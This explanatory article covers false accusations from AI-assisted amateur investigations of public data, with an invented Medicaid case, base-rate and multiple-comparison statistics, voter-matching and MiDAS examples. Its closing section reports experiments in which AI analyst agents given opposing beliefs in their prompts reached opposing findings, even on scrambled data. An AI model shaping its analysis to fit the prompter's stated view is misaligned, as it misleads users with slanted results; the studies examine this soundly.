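# False accusations from AI-assisted amateur investigations of public data

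## How an AI-assisted amateur investigation works

In an AI-assisted amateur investigation, someone with neither official powers nor professional training in the relevant field searches public data for wrongdoing and hands much of the work to an AI system. Public data means records, images or documents that anyone may lawfully obtain, such as government spending files, company registers, scientific papers, photographs on social media and court exhibits. Intelligence analysts and journalists have long used such material, a practice known as "open-source intelligence". *The AI Spy*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how AI has opened the practice to ordinary people, who can now process more text and images than any human could get through.

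The main forms differ in the data they use. Some people screen spending records for payments that look too large or grow too fast. Others check published papers for duplicated images, copied text or impossible statistics. Face-search services such as PimEyes let a user identify a stranger from a photograph, and a language model can search released emails or court files for names and connections. Every form can turn up evidence that looks like guilt but has an innocent explanation. A scientist may have pasted the wrong image into a figure, or a man in somebody's address book may share a name with someone notorious. A bystander may look like the suspect, which is how online crowds have named the wrong person after shootings.

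Amateur investigators also find real wrongdoing. The Sedition Hunters, a volunteer community that Kurt Luther's laboratory at Virginia Tech has studied, helped the FBI and the Capitol Police identify people who took part in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The practical question is therefore how to prevent false accusations without preventing discoveries like these.

### An invented case, from download to post

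Suppose a man with a free weekend and no background in health care downloads a public billing file. For each clinic and each month, the file lists the procedures billed, the number of patients and the amount paid by Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. It resembles the file that the federal government released in February 2026. *Over easy or undercooked?* (Davis, 2026) gives the size of that file as 10 gigabytes and more than 227 million rows. An ordinary spreadsheet program cannot open a file that large, and a few years ago the project would probably have ended there. Now an AI analyst (an AI agent that writes and runs code to analyse a dataset and reports a conclusion) loads the file for him in minutes.

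A trained investigator would spend this stage learning what the columns mean. For example, a "provider" in the released Medicaid data can be a single practitioner, a group practice or an entire county health department, according to KFF's *What Newly Released Medicaid Data Do and Don't Tell Us* (2026). A ranking that ignores these differences can compare one nurse with a county health department.

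The man skips this and asks for anomalies that might be fraud. The AI analyst calculates how fast each clinic's billing has grown and sorts the clinics from fastest to slowest. The method is reasonable. McKenzie, who worked for the payments company Stripe, recommends sorting new accounts by growth in *Fraud Investigation is Believing Your Lying Eyes*, because a fraud has to keep inflating its figures to cover earlier lies. He adds that the same sort will also turn up large legitimate companies that have just opened an account. Such work has become much cheaper. McKenzie reckons that an investigator with no technical skills could have a language model trace the links within a suspected fraud network during a fast-food lunch, for less than the price of the meal. Government agencies used to need a software contract and several years to do the same thing.

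Official investigators take more steps before they produce a list of leads. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, hires contractors to look into suspicious billing. Under CMS's manual for that work, *Medicaid Investigations Audits*, a contractor first reviews the data, clarifies how the payment policy should be read and gets the state's agreement on the focus of the investigation. The contractor then submits potential leads, which CMS must approve before the contractor screens them. The state knows the payment rules, which explain much of what looks odd in a billing file to an analyst who doesn't know them.

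The top entry on the man's list is a clinic whose monthly billing jumped from $50,000 to $200,000. This entry is a flag, meaning a search result that marks a person, business or document as suspicious. People who produce flags for a living attach little weight to a single one. *OIG expands data analytics*, from the inspector general of the Texas health agency, says that unusual billing "does not necessarily indicate wrongdoing" but may justify a closer review. The *Methodology* page of a public dashboard covering 522,900 Medicaid providers tells readers to treat every flag as a question about why something is unusual. It also lists innocent causes that routinely set off the dashboard's own tests, including specialty drugs, billing by the day, academic medical centres and organisations with many practitioners.

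The man looks up the clinic with the AI's help and quickly finds the owner's name, an old-fashioned website and a street-level photograph of a drab one-storey building. None of this indicates whether the bills were honest, but because he has already seen the ranking, the building looks to him like a front for fraud.

The clinic had taken over a larger one, which billed $150,000 a month and whose owner was retiring. After the takeover, both practices billed under the smaller clinic's number, so its total quadrupled even though the two practices together treated no more patients than before. The file shows the larger clinic's billing stopping in the same month that the smaller one's jumps. If the man had asked the AI analyst to look for a nearby clinic whose billing stopped that month, he would have had his answer about a minute later. An AI analyst can search for innocent explanations as easily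 as guilty ones, at least when the explanation is in the data, but someone has to ask it to.

Public data often doesn't contain the explanation for an unusual pattern. *Before You Cry 'Fraud'*, by Guyer, Herring and Nolan, gives the example of rapid growth in a state's home health care. The state may have succeeded in moving people out of nursing homes, or a criminal syndicate may be billing under stolen identities, and the spending totals look alike in both cases. Telling them apart takes context, such as a change in eligibility rules, and then a formal investigation with access to records that the public cannot see. Texas OIG's *Fraud Detection Operation efforts lead to investigations* describes a case in which algorithms flagged the claims of three behavioural health providers. Staff reviewed the claims further, opened a preliminary investigation and examined the providers' records. They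 then referred all three to a full investigation to determine whether anyone had broken a rule. State agencies must also have a way, which amateurs lack, to ask patients whether they received the services billed in their names.

Outsiders can run some easy checks of their own. McKenzie once suggested that fraud analysts ask a business for a quick phone video of its premises, which a real machine shop can make in a minute but a fictitious one will struggle to produce. McKenzie also suggests calling a supposed cleaning company and asking for a quote. A similar call to the clinic would have settled our case, because the receptionist would have mentioned the takeover.

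Professionals build asking for the other side's account into their procedures. The rules for US government auditors, in the Government Accountability Office's *Reporting Standards for Performance Audits*, include obtaining the views of the responsible officials. Fraud investigators do not always ask first, since a warning can give a suspect time to destroy evidence. Under the federal Medicaid regulations, eCFR's *Program Integrity*, a state may suspend a provider's payments without prior notice. But it must normally send notice within five days, and the notice must state the provider's right to submit written evidence.

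Without calling anyone, the man has the AI draft a post that names the clinic and says it is stealing $2.4 million a year from taxpayers. The post turns the flag into an accusation, a statement to others that an identifiable person or business did wrong. Whether or not the charge is true, the figure is wrong. It is the clinic's total annual billing, whereas a CMS contractor would count as "dollars at risk" only the money for the services that stood out.

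Certified fraud examiners may not write such a sentence even after a full inquiry. The standards of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) require sufficient, reliable and relevant evidence, and forbid any opinion on a person's legal guilt. Gill's *How to Write a Report Without Declaring Guilt or Innocence* illustrates the rule with Bernard Madoff, who ran a well-known Ponzi scheme. An examiner writing before his conviction could have said that Madoff took people's money, that they believed it was invested, that it was not, and that he paid earlier investors with money from later ones. The examiner could also have said that this was consistent with a Ponzi scheme, but no more than that. An equally careful sentence about the clinic, which few people would share, would say that billing under this number quadrupled in a month and that the file does not show why.

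He could also have sent the flag to the state. A Medicaid agency that receives a complaint from any source must do a preliminary investigation to decide whether a full one is warranted, and under a 2018 CMS instruction, contractors screen allegations from the internet and the news media the same way as other leads. If he had gone to the state, the mistake would have led only to a letter or a phone call to the clinic.

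An account with a large following repeats the post. Strangers call the clinic's front desk, and someone publishes the owner's home address. On the third day, the clinic posts its takeover papers online. The man deletes his post, but copies stay online.

AI made every step up to the accusation easier: opening the file, writing the code, ranking the clinics, looking up the owner, and drafting the post. It helped much less with the work that would have cleared the clinic, which is mostly getting records from the people who hold them and waiting for answers. When suspicious cases become easier to flag but not to clear, more of them are published unchecked. The professionals Communications of the ACM interviewed value the same tools but are wary of them. Sarah Cammarata, a corporate intelligence analyst, credits AI with taking over data collection that can last days or weeks, but wants everything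 a language model returns verified two or three times against other sources because a result can look plausible and be false.

### Findings and error rates

The clinic was a false positive, a flag on someone who did nothing wrong. It never faced a finding, which is the conclusion of someone who has the authority to decide, has seen the records and has heard the accused.

In a second invented example, a file lists 1,010 clinics, of which 10 cheat and 1,000 are honest. A search flags 50 of them, which turn out to be 5 cheats and 45 honest clinics.

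| Term | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of wrongdoers in the group searched | 10 of 1,010, about 1% |
| False positive rate | Share of innocent cases that the test flags | 45 of 1,000, or 4.5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are truly wrongdoing | 5 of 50, or 10% |

Nine of every ten clinics on this list are honest, even though the search has a false positive rate of 4.5%. That rate is the percentage of all honest clinics that the search wrongly flags. It is easy to misread as meaning that the search is right about 95% of the time.

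McKenzie illustrates the base rate with a pond where half the fish are blue. Someone who catches nine blue fish there will look skilled at finding them, though the catch is almost entirely due to how common they are. A high base rate can likewise make an amateur's method look better than it is, but it also means that even a crude search will find real fraud in a programme where cheating is common. Critics who dismiss the result because the method was poor may therefore be wrong about the facts.

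### Fraud, error and improper payments

Even if the clinic's bills did contain mistakes, that would not make them fraudulent, because fraud requires intent. The Medicaid regulations define fraud as an intentional deception by someone who knows that it could bring an unauthorised benefit. The same regulations define abuse to cover practices that cost the programme money unnecessarily, such as billing for services that patients did not medically need, without requiring deceit. GAO's *Combating Fraud* (2026) defines waste as careless or extravagant spending.

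Improper payments are the category that amateurs most often mistake for fraud. An improper payment is any payment that an agency should not have made or that it made in the wrong amount, including underpayments. All fraudulent payments are improper, but many improper payments involve no fraud. Federal agencies estimated about $186 billion in improper payments for the 2025 fiscal year, a figure that looks like a total for theft to anyone who does not know the term. Agencies are at fault for some improper payments. GAO's *Improper Payments and Fraud* (2023) gives the example of an agency that pays a dead person because it did not check the government's register of deaths, which it had access to. Payments made because an agency did not check information available to it made up 58.8% of the estimate for 2022.

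CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) puts Medicaid's improper payments at 6.12% of spending, or $37.39 billion. It attributes 77.17% of that sum to insufficient documentation, which it describes as generally not a sign of fraud or abuse. The other $8.5 billion or so is neither the amount stolen nor a ceiling on it. Reviewers check whether the paperwork supports a payment, and a careful fraudster can supply paperwork that does. In the programme that subsidises private health insurance premiums, about 43% of the improper payments went to the right recipient in the right amount, but someone had missed a procedural step.

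Agency officials decide whether a payment was improper, but only a court or another adjudicating body can determine that it was fraud. GAO accepts that the full extent of fraud will probably never be known, because much of it never reaches a court. McKenzie is more critical of this standard. By McKenzie's account, state investigators in Minnesota believed that more than half of the money reimbursed to daycare centres was going to fraud, while other officials would count only fraud that had led to a criminal conviction, and there were few convictions.

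Medicaid regulations define a stage between a tip and a conviction, called a "credible allegation of fraud". The allegation can start from a hotline call or from mining claims data, which is what the man with the billing file was doing. It becomes credible once the state has verified it and carefully reviewed the evidence in the individual case. The state must then normally suspend payments to the provider during the investigation, and must lift the suspension if the evidence proves insufficient.

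## Why most flags are wrong when wrongdoing is rare

When wrongdoing is rare, most of the people on a list of flags can be honest, as they were in the invented file of 1,010 clinics. Amateurs therefore need to verify their flags, just as a state does. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how the share of wrong flags depends on the quality of the test and on how common wrongdoing is (the base rate).

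### From error rates to precision

*Anomalies in $1.09 Trillion of Medicaid Claims Data*, an independent analysis of the released billing file, counts 617,503 billing providers. Nobody knows what share of them commit fraud, but suppose it is 1%. Suppose too that a test flags 90% of fraudulent providers and only 5% of honest ones, which would make it much better than sorting by growth.

There would then be about 6,175 fraudulent providers and 611,328 honest ones. The test would flag about 5,560 of the fraudulent providers and about 30,570 of the honest ones, so only 15% of the flagged providers would be fraudulent. If 0.1% of all providers were fraudulent, the test would flag about 560 fraudulent providers and 30,840 honest ones, and less than 2% of those flagged would be fraudulent.

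The same steps work for any numbers. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate (the share of wrongdoers that the test flags) and f for the false positive rate. Among N providers, the test produces N × b × d true flags and N × (1 − b) × f false ones. Precision is the true flags divided by all flags, and N cancels out:

precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

A bigger file therefore produces more flags, but the same share of them are wrong. The formula also shows that, at a base rate of 1%, a test that detects 90% of frauds can reach 90% precision only if it flags no more than about one honest provider in 1,000. Amateurs seldom know whether their method comes close to this, because measuring a false positive rate requires a set of providers already known to be honest.

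Dividing the true flags by the false ones gives a version of the rule that is easier to use in one's head:

odds of guilt after a flag = b ÷ (1 − b) × d ÷ f

The last part, d ÷ f, is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the person is guilty than if they are innocent. Here it is 90 ÷ 5, or 18. A provider's odds of fraud start at 1 to 99, and a flag raises them to 18 to 99, which is again a probability of 15%. The flag makes fraud much more likely than before, but fraud is still unlikely because the starting odds were so low.

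A second positive result from a test of the same quality multiplies the odds by 18 again, to 324 to 99, a probability of about 77%. The table gives the precision of such tests at different base rates.

| Base rate | Precision after one test | Precision after two independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 24% |
| 1% | 15% | 77% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% |
| 50% | 95% | 99.7% |

Even if 77% of the flags were correct, someone who published the whole list would accuse about 1,530 honest providers. Adding the second test would also miss some frauds, since only 81% of frauds would fail both tests.

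The improvement depends on the two tests going wrong for unrelated reasons. Payments, claims and patient numbers usually rise together, and the hypothetical clinic that took over its neighbour would have shown a jump in all three. Suppose that a test of claims growth flags 95% of the frauds already on the payments list, but also 80% of the honest providers on it. It would raise precision only from 15% to 18%. Asking an AI analyst to double-check its list has the same weakness if it looks at the same columns again. Asking patients whether they received their treatment is a much better second test, because a takeover would not affect their answers.

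How much precision an investigator needs depends on how the results will be used. A list on which one name in seven is a fraud would be very useful to a state auditor choosing which files to open, because opening a file on an honest provider takes only a few hours of work. Publishing the same list would falsely accuse six honest providers for every fraudulent one.

### Running many tests

So far the investigator has run one or two tests, chosen in advance. An AI analyst can run hundreds in an afternoon. With enough tests, some results look striking by chance alone, which is known as the multiple comparisons problem.

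An honest clinic subjected to 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of failing at least one, because its chance of passing all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A post that describes only the failed test will look like solid evidence, and readers have no way of knowing about the other 19. Choices about how to clean and group the data, known as forking paths, create even more opportunities for false alarms.

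Applying a single test to many providers has a similar effect. Analysts often describe an outlier by its distance from the average in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely values spread. If billing followed a bell curve, about 0.135% of providers would bill more than three standard deviations above the average. About 825 of the 611,328 honest providers would therefore look suspicious.

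Extreme values are far more common in billing data than a bell curve predicts. For one code covering community support, *Anomalies in $1.09 Trillion of Medicaid Claims Data* reports a median of about 257 claims per patient, while one provider in a hundred bills more than 3,352. If the data don't follow a bell curve, the only guarantee that always holds is that at most one value in nine lies more than three standard deviations from the mean.

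The same analysis puts one provider's growth at 157 standard deviations above the typical change. If growth followed a bell curve, the probability of such a value would be a decimal point followed by more than 5,000 zeros, so the result mostly shows that a bell curve is the wrong model. The figure may also be a mistake, since the provider's billing had grown 157-fold. Several of the analysis's largest outliers are public mental health departments and companies that handle the billing for thousands of individual carers. *Anomalies in $1.09 Trillion of Medicaid Claims Data* includes the caveat "Anomaly is not fraud", but also labels named providers "critical".

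Two common corrections for multiple comparisons start from the p-value, the probability that an honest provider would show a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. With 20 tests and a 5% limit, each result must have a p-value below 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. For 617,503 providers, the threshold falls to about one in 12 million, which corresponds to a result 5.2 standard deviations above the mean on a bell curve. Hardly any honest provider would cross that threshold by luck, but a fraudulent provider that inflated its bills moderately wouldn't cross it either.

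The other correction, false discovery rate control, accepts some false alarms but limits their share of the list. In the usual procedure, the Benjamini-Hochberg method, the analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each rank a higher threshold than the one before. Suppose five clinics have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60, and the limit is 5%. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third clinic is the last under its threshold, so the analyst flags the first three. The Bonferroni correction would use a threshold of 0.01 for all five and flag only the first. If the tests are independent, false flags will make up, on average, no more than 5% of the list.

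Both methods need a complete count of the tests. An AI analyst that ran 200 queries and reported one has to correct for all 200. Both methods also need p-values calculated from a realistic model of how honest providers bill, and these are hard to get because billing data has heavy tails.

Even a perfect correction removes only the flags that arise by chance. The hypothetical clinic's billing really did quadruple, so its flag would have remained after any of these procedures.

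### The prosecutor's fallacy and a chess champion's winning streak

Accusations based on data often take the form "the odds of this happening innocently are one in a million". Even if the figure is right, it is the probability of the evidence if the person is innocent. Readers take it for the probability that the person is innocent given the evidence, a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy. *Kramnik vs Nakamura* (Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov, 2024) illustrates the difference with basketball, where nearly everyone in the NBA practises hard but hardly anyone who practises hard plays in the NBA.

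In November 2023 Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, suggested in a blog post that Hikaru Nakamura, a five-time US champion, might have cheated online. Nakamura had scored 45.5 points in a run of 46 three-minute games, and Kramnik argued that such a streak was too improbable. He later presented a table in which the streak implied a playing strength of 3627 on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating system, compared with Nakamura's actual rating of about 3300.

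Maharaj and colleagues first calculated the probability of the streak. Nakamura's opponents had an average rating of 2933, far enough below his own to give him odds of about 8.2 to 1, or an 89% chance, of winning each game. If the draw counts as a failure to win, the probability of exactly 45 wins in 46 games is 2.86%, or about one in 35. That is unusual for any particular set of 46 games, but far from impossible.

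For the base rate, Maharaj and colleagues used an estimate by Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, that about one online player in 10,000 cheats. They also assumed that a cheat would be certain to produce the streak, the assumption most favourable to Kramnik. The streak then has a likelihood ratio of 35, which raises the probability of cheating from one in 10,000 to about one in 290 and leaves a 99.65% probability that Nakamura played honestly.

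The answer depends heavily on Anand's guess. The probability of innocence falls to 93.5% if one in 500 players cheats, and to 74% if one in 100 does. Someone who believes that cheating is widespread in online chess could therefore find the streak fairly suspicious without committing any fallacy, but they would need more than the streak to support that belief.

Nakamura's defence was that Kramnik had picked 46 games out of more than 3,500. Maharaj and colleagues call this a fallacy too, citing the likelihood principle, which holds that the evidence in a set of data doesn't depend on why someone stopped collecting it. The principle is sound for someone who looks at all the data, but Kramnik's argument rested on one stretch, and the other games are evidence too. More than 3,500 games make up about 76 separate blocks of 46. If the opposition had been similar throughout, an honest Nakamura would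 have had roughly a 90% chance of winning exactly 45 games in at least one block. His objection describes the multiple comparisons problem, which makes the streak look even less remarkable.

Chess.com had information that outsiders lacked. Its fair-play team generated nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating, according to *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026), which calls the episode "the canonical false positive".

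*Chess Signatures of Play* also proposes a test for people who keep checking the same player. Checking again after every game is another form of multiple comparisons, because each check is another chance to flag an honest player by luck. The test keeps a running score of the evidence against honest play, designed so that an honest player has only a small, fixed chance of ever crossing the threshold, however often anyone checks. In 400 simulated runs of 46 games by an honest player of Nakamura's strength and style, it raised no false alarms. It has almost no power to detect subtle cheating, however, so passing it does not prove that a player is honest. The limit on false alarms also applies to each player separately, so a site that accepted a 1% risk for each of 10,000 honest players could still expect up to 100 false flags.

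Courts have made the same mistake with far worse results. Maharaj and colleagues cite the case of Sally Clark, a British solicitor wrongly convicted of murdering her two children. The prosecution put the chance of two natural deaths in the family at one in 73 million by treating the deaths as independent. But siblings share genes and a home, so one natural death can make another more likely. Even a correct figure would have meant little until someone compared it with the chance of a mother killing two of her children, which is also tiny.

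### Counting the errors in voter lists

Any amateur can search for people who voted twice by matching names and birth dates, and researchers have measured the precision of this search.

Two records with the same name and birth date may belong to different people, and such coincidences become more likely in large files because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of people. If a voter file contains 28 men named John Smith born in 1970, there are 378 possible pairs. Each pair has about a one in 365 chance of sharing a birthday, so we should expect about one match even if nobody has voted twice.

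In 2008, McDonald and Levitt applied this reasoning to New Jersey's voters in the 2004 presidential election. They found 884 pairs of voting records with the same first name, last name and date of birth. They simulated how many pairs would match by coincidence, assuming that birthdays fall evenly through the year. From this, they estimated that 300 to 500 people had voted twice.

That estimate was probably still much too high. Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020), in *One Person, One Vote*, point out that names go in and out of fashion, so people who share a name tend to be close in age. Some names also depend on the time of year, so women called June are often born in June. When they allowed for these patterns in a national file of 104 million votes from 2012, they estimated about a tenth as many double votes as the earlier method had. They also estimated that about 97% of the file's 763,133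 matching pairs were two different people.

Errors in the records may account for much of the remaining 3%. Goel and colleagues describe a local television report that a North Carolina legislator had voted in two states in the same election. His mother had cast the vote in the other state, but a poll manager's mistake led her to sign next to her son's old registration instead of her own. If clerks wrongly mark 1.3% of unused registrations as used, and miss real votes at the same rate, those errors would explain nearly all the apparent double votes in the country. An audit in Philadelphia found such false marks on about 1% of unused registrations.

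Goel and colleagues could check their model against a better source, the 2012 list that Iowa gave them from Interstate Crosscheck. In this programme, states compared their voter rolls and received lists of people who matched on name and birth date. Where the data existed, Iowa's list also showed whether the last four digits of the two social security numbers agreed. Two different people with the same name and birth date have only a one in 10,000 chance of sharing those digits. In 1,483 of the pairs with known digits, both registrations had been used to vote, and the digits agreed in seven of these.

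| What an investigator might claim from a match on name and birth date | Share of Iowa pairs with known digits for which it holds |
|---|---|
| The two registrations belong to one person | 25,987 of 34,900, about 74% |
| Where both registrations voted, one person voted twice | At most 7 of 1,483, about 0.5% |

Both rows use the same matching rule, which was fairly good at finding people who had moved and left an old registration behind but terrible at finding double voters. Crosscheck nevertheless announced in 2013 that it had found 1,395,074 "potential duplicate voters", a phrase readers could easily take for an accusation of fraud. Goel and colleagues calculate that cancelling the older registration in each matched pair could have blocked more than 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented.

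Party claims about double voting have been no more reliable. In New Jersey, claims by both parties suggested that 4,397 people had voted twice in 2004. *The Truth About Voter Fraud*, the trade union CWA's summary of research by the Brennan Center, a legal institute, reports that only eight cases were substantiated. The true number could be somewhat higher, since some real cases leave too little evidence to substantiate them.

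Many of the false matches were easy to avoid. The Brennan Center's *Investigator's Guide to "Voter Fraud"* advises anyone checking such a list to ask whether the match accounted for middle initials and suffixes such as "Jr.". In New Hampshire, officials or activists flagged 22 pairs of voters for possible double voting, but the two voters in every pair had different middle names.

An investigator can also test a matching rule before using it. Good Authority's *Pence's voter fraud commission will almost certainly find thousands of duplicate registrations* describes a test in which researchers built a file of more than 150 million voter records that contained no duplicates. They then removed a column of data and matched the file against itself. Every match had to be false, so the number of matches was the number of errors. An AI analyst could write a smaller version of this test in a few minutes.

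### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, treated flags as findings between October 2013 and August 2015, when it let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether benefit claimants had committed fraud.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS worked, relying mainly on the claimants' complaint. The system spread the income an employer reported for a quarter evenly over the weeks. Suppose a man earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, lost his job and truthfully reported no income for the second half. Spread over 13 weeks, his pay comes to $500 a week, so he appears to have hidden $500 in every week he claimed benefits.

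The system then sent him an online questionnaire, often to an account he no longer used. If he didn't reply within ten days, it recorded that he had intentionally deceived the agency. The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times the amount. Silence was almost worthless as evidence because its likelihood ratio was close to 1: an innocent person who never saw the questionnaire was as unlikely to reply as a guilty one. Amateurs who treat an unanswered email as a sign of guilt make the same mistake.

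Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* also point to a fault in importing data, which often left the system without the information needed to judge a case.

The 93% in that title is the best-known figure about MiDAS, and Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024) also gives it as the system's error rate. It comes from a review of 22,427 automated decisions, only part of the total. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported 53,633 flagged cases. The agency reversed 47.5% of the cases it reviewed in early 2017, according to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

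The final count, in the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covers 62,784 fraud findings that the claimants had not appealed.

| How the agency had reached the finding | Cases | Share reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | About 70% |

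Only 15% of the findings the computer made alone held up, which happens to match the result of the hypothetical Medicaid test. Findings that had also gone to an investigator held up much better, though the agency may have sent investigators the stronger cases. Even so, nearly half of these were wrong. A human check adds little if the investigator accepts the same misleading figures.

Most of the people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but hadn't meant to cheat. MiDAS was therefore much better at finding overpayments than the 85% suggests. Like the Crosscheck list, it went badly wrong when someone used its matches to make a more serious claim than the data supported.

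The agency refunded $20.8 million, and WKAR (2017) reported that the state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people. By then some claimants had lost homes or gone bankrupt. State of Michigan (2022) announced a further $20 million settlement, which a court approved in January 2024. It covered only about 3,000 people, because the state's Supreme Court had excluded anyone from whom the agency first took money before March 9, 2015. A separate federal suit against the agency's supervisors failed because, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

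Other governments have made similar errors. *The Shakedown State* (Eubanks, 2022) describes Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which divided people's yearly earnings by 26 to estimate their income for each fortnight. The government later promised to repay 381,000 wrongly issued debts.

Eubanks also describes a case where fraud was far from rare. In late 2020, while organised criminals were exploiting pandemic benefits, California had a company screen 10 million unemployment claims. The software flagged 1.1 million, and the state stopped payment on all of them. At least 600,000 turned out to be legitimate, so precision was at most 45%. If nearly all the unflagged claims were legitimate, the false positive rate was only about 6%.

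### When investigators choose where to look

McKenzie and other fraud specialists reasonably object to these calculations that sensible investigators don't search at random. An investigator who starts where fraud is common has a higher base rate, so more of the flags are correct. In the table of precision above, flags from the same test are right 15% of the time at a base rate of 1% and 95% of the time at a base rate of 50%.

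McKenzie suggests several ways to find such places. The simplest is to look at what known fraudsters are doing now, since they usually commit fraud again. Fraudsters also tend to share accountants, mail services and banks with lax controls, so one proven case can lead to others. They favour new, fast-growing programmes that still lack strong defences against fraud. McKenzie would rather search pandemic relief or non-emergency medical transport than Social Security, where a fraudster would have to wait decades for a fictitious person to reach pension age.

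Strong evidence can also overcome a low base rate. Suppose that half of all fraudulent providers have no premises at their registered address, and that one honest provider in 500 also has none there because of typing errors or a recent move. Finding no premises then has a likelihood ratio of 250. At a base rate of 1%, it raises the probability of fraud to about 72% by itself, and to about 98% if the provider has also failed the earlier test for unrelated reasons. These figures are invented, but they show why one visit can be more informative than a hundred more queries on the same spreadsheet.

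McKenzie's best example is Feeding Our Future, a Minnesota organisation at the centre of a meals fraud that has produced 50 guilty pleas. Its claims grew by 578% a year for two years, compared with 369% for Uber in its best year. Growth alone would have been weak evidence of fraud, as the clinic's takeover shows. But an honest operation serving the millions of meals that Feeding Our Future claimed would almost certainly have left witnesses, and McKenzie remarks that it was hard to find anyone in Minneapolis who had eaten one.

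State investigators in Minnesota gathered similar evidence about childcare centres. They filmed buildings with no children in them at times when the billing paperwork listed particular children as present. This evidence was strong because the video contradicted specific billing records. A stranger who finds the door locked one afternoon learns much less, because honest centres don't let strangers in to see the children, and some may be closed at that hour.

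The argument works best when the base rate comes from earlier audits or convictions and the investigator applies it only to the group they covered. Base rates are easy to misapply. For example, the Minnesota investigators believed that more than half of the money reimbursed to daycares was fraudulent. If a few large centres took most of it, the share of centres that cheated could be far below half, and a randomly chosen centre would probably be honest. An investigator can also count the same evidence twice, by picking a group of clinics because they grew quickly and then citing their growth as a sign of fraud.

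The likelihood ratio needs the same care because it depends on how often honest businesses show the sign. McKenzie mentions a San Francisco address that belongs to a popular mail-handling service. Many technology start-ups share it, which makes them look like a group of shell companies. A mailbox address shared with several convicted fraudsters, at a provider that few honest firms use, would be stronger evidence of fraud.

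McKenzie also distinguishes weak signs from proof. He imagines a new business whose first four customers were all customers of an organisation since exposed as a fraud. They may have sold their identities to that organisation, been naive, or had their details stolen. McKenzie thinks the overlap justifies a closer look at the new business, but probably isn't enough to convict the customers of anything.

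## Experiments on AI agents that analyse data

A false positive rate applies to a particular test, which the analyst has to choose first. The man with the billing file could have measured growth in payments, claims or patients, over a month, a quarter or a year. He could have expressed it as an amount or a percentage, included or excluded very small clinics, and compared each clinic with all the others or only with those in its own speciality. Each option is defensible, and together they allow 72 different analyses (3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2), so a clinic can rank first in one and look ordinary in the other 71.

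The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the "garden of forking paths" in 2013. It can mislead even someone who runs a single test. As Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng explain in *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a p-value can become invalid if the analyst chose the test after seeing the data. Suppose the man scrolls through the file, notices a clinic with surprisingly many patients and only then decides to rank clinics by number of patients. He has run one test, but he would have chosen a different test if the file had been different, and the p-value doesn't account for that.

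Experts disagree for the same reason. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 project in which 29 research teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

In a pilot study for *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), AI analysts did not all settle on a single best analysis, even though developers train them to give the best answer. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) gave six models identical tasks and also got differing results. Some of the differences came from how the code sorted tied records, which changed which record counted as the first. Hardly anyone would think to mention such a choice. Balaji and colleagues call it a "silent decision" when it appears in the code but not in the written report.

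### Opposing beliefs, same data

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether a belief stated in the prompt changes what an AI analyst reports. They chose four disputed questions: how immigration affects public support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good or bad for people, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question they wrote two short paragraphs stating opposing beliefs, and gave each paragraph to 20 agents. Every prompt also told the agent to analyse the data rigorously, and none asked for a particular result.

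The agents ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Sonnet 4.6 model. In each of ten rounds, an agent fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results and decided what to try next. At the end it chose one of its 100 models as its headline finding.

For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues compared the agents with 42 human research teams whose views on immigration were known. Anti-immigration teams tended to find that immigration lowers support for welfare, and pro-immigration teams tended to find the opposite. The average gap between their estimates was 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. The gap between the two groups of agents was 0.020, or 72% of the human gap. Agents with opposing beliefs also gave different answers to the other three questions.

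Miao and colleagues then randomly reassigned the immigration figures among countries and years, which broke any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two groups of agents still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.008. Since both groups had the same scrambled file, the gap must have come from their choices.

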